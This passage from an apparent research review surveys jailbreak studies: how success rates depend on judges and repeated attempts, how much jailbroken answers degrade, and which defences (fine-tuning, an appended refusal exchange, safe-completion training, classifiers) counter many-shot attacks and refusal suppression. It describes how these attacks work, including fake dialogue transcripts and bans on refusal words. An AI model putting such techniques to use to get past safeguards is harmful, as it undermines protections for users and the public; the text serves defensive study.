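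The researchers had not checked their Qwen3 judge against human labels, and the same model had helped write the persuasion prompts. Even so, the disagreement isn't just a matter of taste, because some responses only translated the request without answering it.

Stronger judges still disagree about which attacks succeeded. Franco used an automatic scorer to flag possible successes against three recent Anthropic models, then had five models from different companies judge the flagged responses. The most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% of them and the strictest 20.0%. Franco counted a success only if four of the five agreed. The table shows how other rules would change the success rates of two attacks in which a second model rewrites the request.

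| Model | One vote | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45 | 3.53 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39 | 8.68 | 5.76 | 1.37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91 | 9.35 | 8.19 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 was the most resistant under every rule, but the weakest was either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1, depending on the number of votes required. The panel could correct only the first scorer's false positives, because the five judges never saw the harmful responses that the scorer had missed.

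### Attempts and requests

An attack that rarely works on one try can succeed on most requests if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. A researcher could truthfully report either a 2% success rate per attempt or an 87% success rate per request over 100 attempts.

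Real attempts are not independent in this way, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that 10 requests out of 100 succeed on a fifth of attempts and the other 90 never succeed. The average is still 2% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each, only about 10% of the requests will have succeeded. In the tests on GPT-5.4, too, some requests failed every time and one always succeeded. Extra attempts also add little at temperature 0, where responses barely vary. If the prompt is revised after each refusal, later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first.

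A plain request can succeed without any attack if it is repeated enough times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* put 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. None had succeeded in the single-response test. After 100 tries, the phrase search counted 100% of the requests as successful, the classifier 80% and the usefulness score 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and judged about 42% of the requests successful. An attack that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with a plain request that also gets 100 tries.

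Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge mistakes 1% of failed responses for successes, and its mistakes are independent. After 50 attempts at each request, it will have wrongly passed at least one response for 39.5% of requests, even if the attack never works. A judge that is accurate on single responses can therefore be unreliable when one passing response out of many counts as a success.

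The same researchers varied the number of tries for two attacks on Vicuna. Nested fictional scenes succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while a method that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% with five searches of up to five rounds. When the researchers allowed five responses for the fictional scenes and only one search of up to five rounds for the rewriting method, the scenes succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole change, because fewer searches also gave the rewriting method fewer starting points.

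Franco measures success per attempt, which makes some rates look smaller than they would per request. Franco applied one set of six fixed disguises, which included few-shot examples, to each of 7,826 requests. Of the 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8, 80 succeeded, or 0.17%. If each success was on a different request, the attacks succeeded on about 1% of requests. Neither figure is a success rate for few-shot attacks, because Franco pools the six disguises.

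### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still receive a poor answer. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying their attacks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and by adding the attacks to harmless test questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, either through a system prompt or by fine-tuning, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

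tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

If a model originally answers 80% of questions correctly and 60% of its jailbroken answers are correct, the jailbreak tax, or relative drop in accuracy, is 25%. The calculation leaves out refusals, so an attack can have a low tax even if the model usually refuses.

Many-shot jailbreaking with 50 to 200 examples reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. Attacks that rewrote the request, such as PAIR, reduced its accuracy in maths by up to 92%. The difference is plausible because a few-shot attack leaves the final question unchanged, whereas rewriting the question may remove a detail needed for the answer. In some versions, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question, so lost details may not be the only cause.

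Souly and colleagues had ranked PAIR among the attacks that produced the most useful answers. The two results are compatible, because StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong answer can be both. Its score is much better than a phrase search, but it doesn't replace checking whether an answer is correct.

More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. All the models came from Anthropic, where the researchers work. Averaged over the jailbreaks and five sets of questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

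Most of Opus 4.6's loss in accuracy came from one set of questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, where it fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, its accuracy fell by about 3 points on average. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best for each jailbreak and set of questions, so the results apply to an attacker who has put some effort into the prompt.

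The study offers only indirect evidence about few-shot attacks and refusal suppression. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which make the model decode the request before it can answer. Better decoding explains much of the improvement in the stronger models. The catalogue describes none of the jailbreaks as refusal suppression. It labels one as many-shot, but its examples are harmless dialogue-classification exercises and do not show an assistant complying with forbidden requests.

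That prompt did badly in a preliminary test of longer tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training searched for information and delegated work to other agents. It cut the model's score by 75.6%, compared with an average of 40.0% for the nine jailbreaks tested. The test had only 30 tasks, and Zhu and colleagues had adapted prompts designed for single questions, so a better adaptation might have lowered the score less. Even so, a jailbreak that only slightly lowers a model's score on multiple-choice questions may do much more damage on a long task.

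Neither study measured how much refusal suppression degrades a model's answers. It may have little effect on accuracy, because it leaves the question intact, as a few-shot attack does. But a ban on negative statements could stop a model from pointing out that a method won't work, which would make some answers worse.

### What to look for in a quoted success rate

A reader who comes across a success rate should look for the following:

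- whether it counts attempts or requests, and how many attempts each request got
- whether success means not refusing, answering the request or giving correct and useful information
- whether anyone checked the judge against human labels on responses to the same kind of attack
- how often plain requests succeeded with the same number of attempts
- how many requests the researchers used, and whether they had developed the attack on the same ones (one reason the abstract attack on GPT-5.4 can be quoted at 100% or 24%)
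- which version of the model they tested, at what temperature, and with which system prompt and filters

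## Which defences work, and against what

Developers can defend against few-shot attacks and refusal suppression while they train a model, when a prompt arrives, while the model writes its answer, or before the user sees it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six stages along these lines. Most of the relevant experiments concern few-shot attacks, and the case for a defence against refusal suppression often rests on how the defence works rather than on a direct test.

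### Training on many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while Claude models went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains it on scores for its own answers. Both raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. Harmful answers became less likely at any given number of examples, but adding examples helped the attacker as much as before. (One figure caption says that the intercept fell, but it also says that harmful behaviour became less likely, which is a rise on this measure.)

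Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model's probability concentrates on its most likely tokens, so a particular harmful answer might look less likely even if the model is no safer. The researchers rescaled the probabilities to check for this, which removed only a small part of the rise.

With a higher intercept, the attacker needs a longer prompt. Suppose the exponent is 0.5, the floor is zero, and training triples the intercept. The attacker then needs nine times as many examples, say 270 instead of 30. If each example takes about 340 tokens, the average in the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used, the prompt grows from about 10,000 tokens to 92,000. That would have been too long for most models in early 2023, but it fits in many current context windows.

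Anil and colleagues then trained a model directly against the attack. They built prompts with up to 10 examples, mixing harmful and harmless questions and answers, and always used a harmless final answer as the training target. They fine-tuned the model on these prompts with supervised learning, then tested it with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again and the exponent barely moved. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result in a smaller model. They conclude that a lasting fix has to lower the exponent or raise the floor.

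Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to resist many-shot attacks, using about 4,000 conversations. These included attacks that end in a refusal or a polite answer, as well as ordinary chats and number puzzles. Half of the attacks used the model's real speaker labels and half used invented ones. After this training, adding more examples to an attack no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of four test sets, and made it only slightly more likely on the fourth.

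The table gives the percentage of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attacks (28 examples for the third set and 48 for the others). In the middle column, the host removes the real labels from the user's text, so the attacker has to make up fake ones.

| Test set | Original model | Original model, labels stripped | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 |
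| Harmful questions, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 |

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the invented labels in their training data, but the two studies also tested different things. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether the protection extends to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on harmful question sets with up to 49 examples and tested on no more than 48. Their flat slope shows that training can work at the lengths it covers, but not that the slope would stay flat at 200 examples. For the first test set, they roughly project that the attack would start to work on the fine-tuned model at about 256 examples.

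They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and say they could not test longer attacks. Kim and colleagues, however, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so someone could check the projection.

The training did not damage the model's ability to learn from harmless examples, at least on a task that required working out a rule about strings of ones and zeros. This is some evidence that developers can weaken many-shot attacks without also weakening in-context learning. The model's MT-Bench score hardly changed (7.85 before and 7.73 after). But in long ordinary conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would fix this.

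They also tried to mark which text came from the user and which from the model by adding vectors to the model's activations. The vectors either had too little effect to stop the attack or also disrupted normal use of the prompt.

### Training a model to stop partway

Safety training changes mostly the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trained models to break off. (This is a different team from Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who separated harmfulness from refusal inside models.) They took a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal s, gave the model the request with an opening of random length from h, and trained it to continue with s. A second part of the training made the harmful answer itself less likely:

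loss = −log P(s | x, opening of h) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log(P(h | x) / P₀(h | x)))

P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as refusing partway becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. For the model that must not reveal how a novel ends, a training prompt might stop at "In the last chapter, the gardener", and the model would learn to follow those words with a refusal.

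Preference training is weaker here because it rewards the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Once that gap is wide, the training signal weakens, even if the refusal is still unlikely in absolute terms. The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as successful attacks under each method on Llama 3 8B. Both trained versions saw harmful openings during training, and the last column is a variant that gives extra weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal.

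| Attack | Original model | Preference training | Weighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening supplied | 54.7 | 21.0 | 3.4 |
| GCG string | 30.7 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| Gradual escalation | 52.1 | 52.1 | 44.7 |

The training works very well when the harmful text is the start of the model's own answer, but poorly when it has built up over earlier turns. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data lacks long conversations. Few-shot attacks also put the harmful material in earlier turns, so the good result in the first row may not carry over to them. Representation Rerouting, which alters a model's internal representations to block harmful answers, showed roughly the opposite pattern on the same model, cutting gradual escalation to 21.3% but leaving supplied openings at 33.8%.

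The study didn't test refusal suppression either. In principle this training should help, because refusal suppression relies on the model finishing what it has started. But the weighted variant puts extra weight on words such as "cannot" and "However", which a refusal-suppression prompt forbids, so the model would have learned to switch to a refusal by using the banned words. An obvious next experiment would be to add such bans to the training prompts, with refusals in unusual words as the right answers.

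### Rewarding safe content in place of refusal

OpenAI has moved away from training models only to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method the company used for GPT-5. The model first learns, from worked examples, to reason about a written safety policy and then choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each final answer by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1:

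reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks the model with the rule about novels how a book ends. The scores below are invented. Revealing the ending might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. Discussing the book's themes without revealing the ending might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the discussion, and the reward does not depend on whether the answer contains an apology.

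Refusal suppression is therefore less effective if the model has learned a safe answer that needs no refusal words, because banning those words leaves that answer available. In the earlier invented example, a ban that removed 95% of the refusals' share raised compliance from 3% to 38%. If the model instead starts with 60% refusals, 37% safe partial answers and 3% compliance, the same ban cuts refusals to 3 points. Compliance then makes up 3 of the remaining 43 points, or 7%. If the ban also removes half of the partial answers, compliance rises to 12%.

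Refusal suppression still has a target because, under the policy, the model should decline when a user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information is general. The requests that matter most therefore still call for a refusal. Many refusal-suppression prompts also forbid disclaimers and negative remarks, and a safe partial answer may need both. Rules demanding full detail would work directly against the partial answer, although that is not quite refusal suppression.

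There is good evidence that safe-content training helps in ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and had people compare their answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. Raters judged 90% of the safe-content model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30%. Unsafe answers from safe-content models also tended to be less dangerous. On prompts about biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the earlier o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. But on openly malicious requests for illicit help, the safe-content model in the controlled pair did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one.

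These tests used prompts from ChatGPT's users, and the published results don't separate out either attack. The closest evidence is Adversa AI's finding that GPT-5 completely resisted the abstract few-shot attack with reasoning on, but not with reasoning cut to a minimum. This fits the idea that the protection depends on the model working through the policy before it answers, although reasoning might help for other reasons.

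*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a similar approach but does not change which requests the model refuses. It steers the model's activations so that the model explains its refusals and offers something constructive. These refusals contain less stock wording for an attacker to forbid.

### Text added to the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add text around the user's message. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attack prompts of 8 to 205 examples. The In-Context Defence, which places 20 harmful questions with real refusals before the attack, cut the share of harmful responses only from 61% to 54% at 205 examples. A warning that the coming question might be a trick, with a short reminder after the question, cut the share to 2% and also worked against the shorter attacks.

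(The paper's main text says these were all requests about deception, while its appendix says they came from all four categories of malicious use. The appendix is probably right. In the paper's main results, the attack succeeded on 73% of deception requests at this length and on about 59% when averaged over the categories, which is close to the 61% here.)

The warning may have done better because it was an instruction, because part of it came after the attack, or both. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues help separate these explanations by testing the same text in different positions. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange in which a user asks about getting past security checks and the model briefly refuses. They designed it to reverse a drift in the model's activations that they think makes the attack work. On Llama 3.1 8B,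 the many-shot attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the exchange at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's request. This supports the suggestion by Wei, Wang and colleagues that refusals might work better after the conversation than before it.

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests for a many-shot attack with 32 examples, as judged by Llama Guard 3. MUSE trains a model on multi-turn attacks. A dash means the researchers could not run the defence on a closed model.

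| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5% | 35.5% | – | – |
| In-Context Defence, ten refusals | 55.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 14.5% | – | – |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The filter did badly because a few-shot prompt is ordinary readable text. Ten refusals at the start worked hardly better than SafeEnd's single refusal in the same position. The attack was already weak on GPT-4o and Gemini, so SafeEnd had only about 6 points to remove.

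The table's undefended rates for Llama and Qwen are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives the same figures for longer attacks. If the text is right, SafeEnd's improvement on Qwen at 32 examples is smaller than the table indicates. The reported rates with the defence stay at or below 4.2% at every length from 32 to 256 examples, so SafeEnd looks effective whether the text or the table is right.

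Putting the exchange at the end also makes the safety scores harder to interpret, because the last request before the model writes is then the developer's. A model that answered that request instead of the attacker's would score as safe, so the scores alone don't show that the model read the attacker's request and refused it. This mistake must be rare with harmless prompts, since Llama's score on school maths problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

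Chen and colleagues did not test SafeEnd against an attacker who knew about it, and they list more adaptive attackers as future work. This is a serious omission because SafeEnd is a single fixed exchange, which the paper prints in full, and adaptive attackers have often beaten defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. The study also did not cover refusal suppression. SafeEnd's refusal opens with an apology, so a user's ban on apologies would contradict the example, and it isn't obvious which the model would follow.

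### Filters, ranked instructions and dialogue history

The remaining defences rely less on the model's own refusal. An input classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. An output classifier reads the answer, usually together with the request, before the user sees it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* lists Llama Guard as an output classifier and WildGuard as a model that can serve as either.

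Input classifiers should suit few-shot attacks, and output classifiers should suit refusal suppression. A few-shot prompt contains many undisguised harmful questions and answers, which gives an input classifier more to detect than a single request would. A refusal-suppression prompt may contain only one harmful request and some unremarkable style rules, such as a ban on apologies. But if the model complies, an output classifier has the same harmful content to detect as it would without those rules.

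Adding a classifier can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. If an attack gets past the model 40% of the time and an output classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, 2% of attempts succeed, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, because an encoded request with an encoded answer, as in the combined attacks that Wei and colleagues tried, could get past both the model and the classifier for the same reason. Restating the request in plain language before checking it may help, as it did for Broomfield and colleagues with requests hidden in pictures.

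Another approach is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's message, then text from web pages and tools. This approach is better suited to defending against prompt injection than against the two attacks here. A user's ban on the word "sorry" doesn't contradict a system prompt that forbids revealing endings, because the model can obey both by declining in other words. Ranking helps only if the model also learns to break the user's style rule when it can't find another way to decline. A few-shot attack may contain no instructions for the model to rank, so the model would have to give a user's examples no more authority than the user's requests.

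Chen and colleagues test a defence called Goal Prioritization, which lowered the success rate of the many-shot attack on Llama only from 63.5% to 52.0%. They cite a paper on ranked instructions for this defence, but elsewhere they describe it as generating five candidate answers and ranking those. That is a different method, so the result is weak evidence on how well ranking instructions works.

Developers can also control who writes the conversation history. Ordinary chat pages already do this, and a website with a chatbot can do the same by keeping the history on its own server, but nearly half of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined did not. Companies can't simply forbid edited histories in an API, because developers have legitimate uses for them, such as supplying examples of the style they want.

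An attacker on a chat page can still paste a fake transcript into one message. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, stripping the real speaker labels from that message stopped nearly all harmful answers but not the insults. They suspect that stripping worked partly because Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to interpret unfamiliar labels. A larger model might be able to interpret them, and on Claude 2.0 altered labels made the insult attack easier. Label stripping takes little effort and is worth doing, but it probably protects the most capable models least.

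Limiting prompt length would also stop the longest attacks, but Anil and colleagues reject this defence because it would prevent people from using the model on long documents.

### The cost in wrongly refused requests

A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so a defence's success rate means little without a count of the harmless requests it refuses. Researchers usually measure this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest and OKTest are two sets of such questions. The table gives the percentage of these questions refused.

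| Defence | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEnd | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| SafeEnd | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| SafeEnd | Qwen2.5 7B, OKTest | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| MUSE | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| MUSE | Qwen2.5 7B, OKTest | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Training to stop partway (weighted) | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | 40.9 | 44.0 |
| Representation Rerouting | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | 40.9 | 40.4 |

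The rates are best compared within a row. The starting rates for two closely related Llama models, 9.0% and 40.9%, are so far apart that the two studies must have run or scored the test differently.

The training defence MUSE tripled Llama's false refusals and still let a quarter of the many-shot attacks through. This trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests isn't inevitable. On a different set of harmless requests, Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model refused fewer than the original model did, without refusing fewer harmful ones. With Zhao, Cai and colleagues' weighted method, false refusals and successful attacks both fell as training went on, although false refusals ended slightly above the original model's level. Both groups included harmless material in their training, which may be what teaches a model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

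Anil and colleagues didn't measure false refusals for the warning paragraph that cut the many-shot attack's success rate to 2%. Warning a model that the next question may be a trick could plausibly make it refuse innocent questions, so it is hard to judge whether the defence is practical.

The defences also slow the model by different amounts. On Llama 3.1 8B with a 64-example prompt, Chen and colleagues measured an extra 0.05 seconds for SafeEnd, 0.3 for ten refusals, 0.9 for the filter and 7.5 for ranking five candidate answers. MUSE added no delay but took 4.2 hours of training.

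The main difficulty for classifiers is that attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else will stop 95 attacks and about 500 harmless requests. About five in six blocked requests are therefore harmless. Lowering the threshold to catch the last few attacks would block even more harmless requests.
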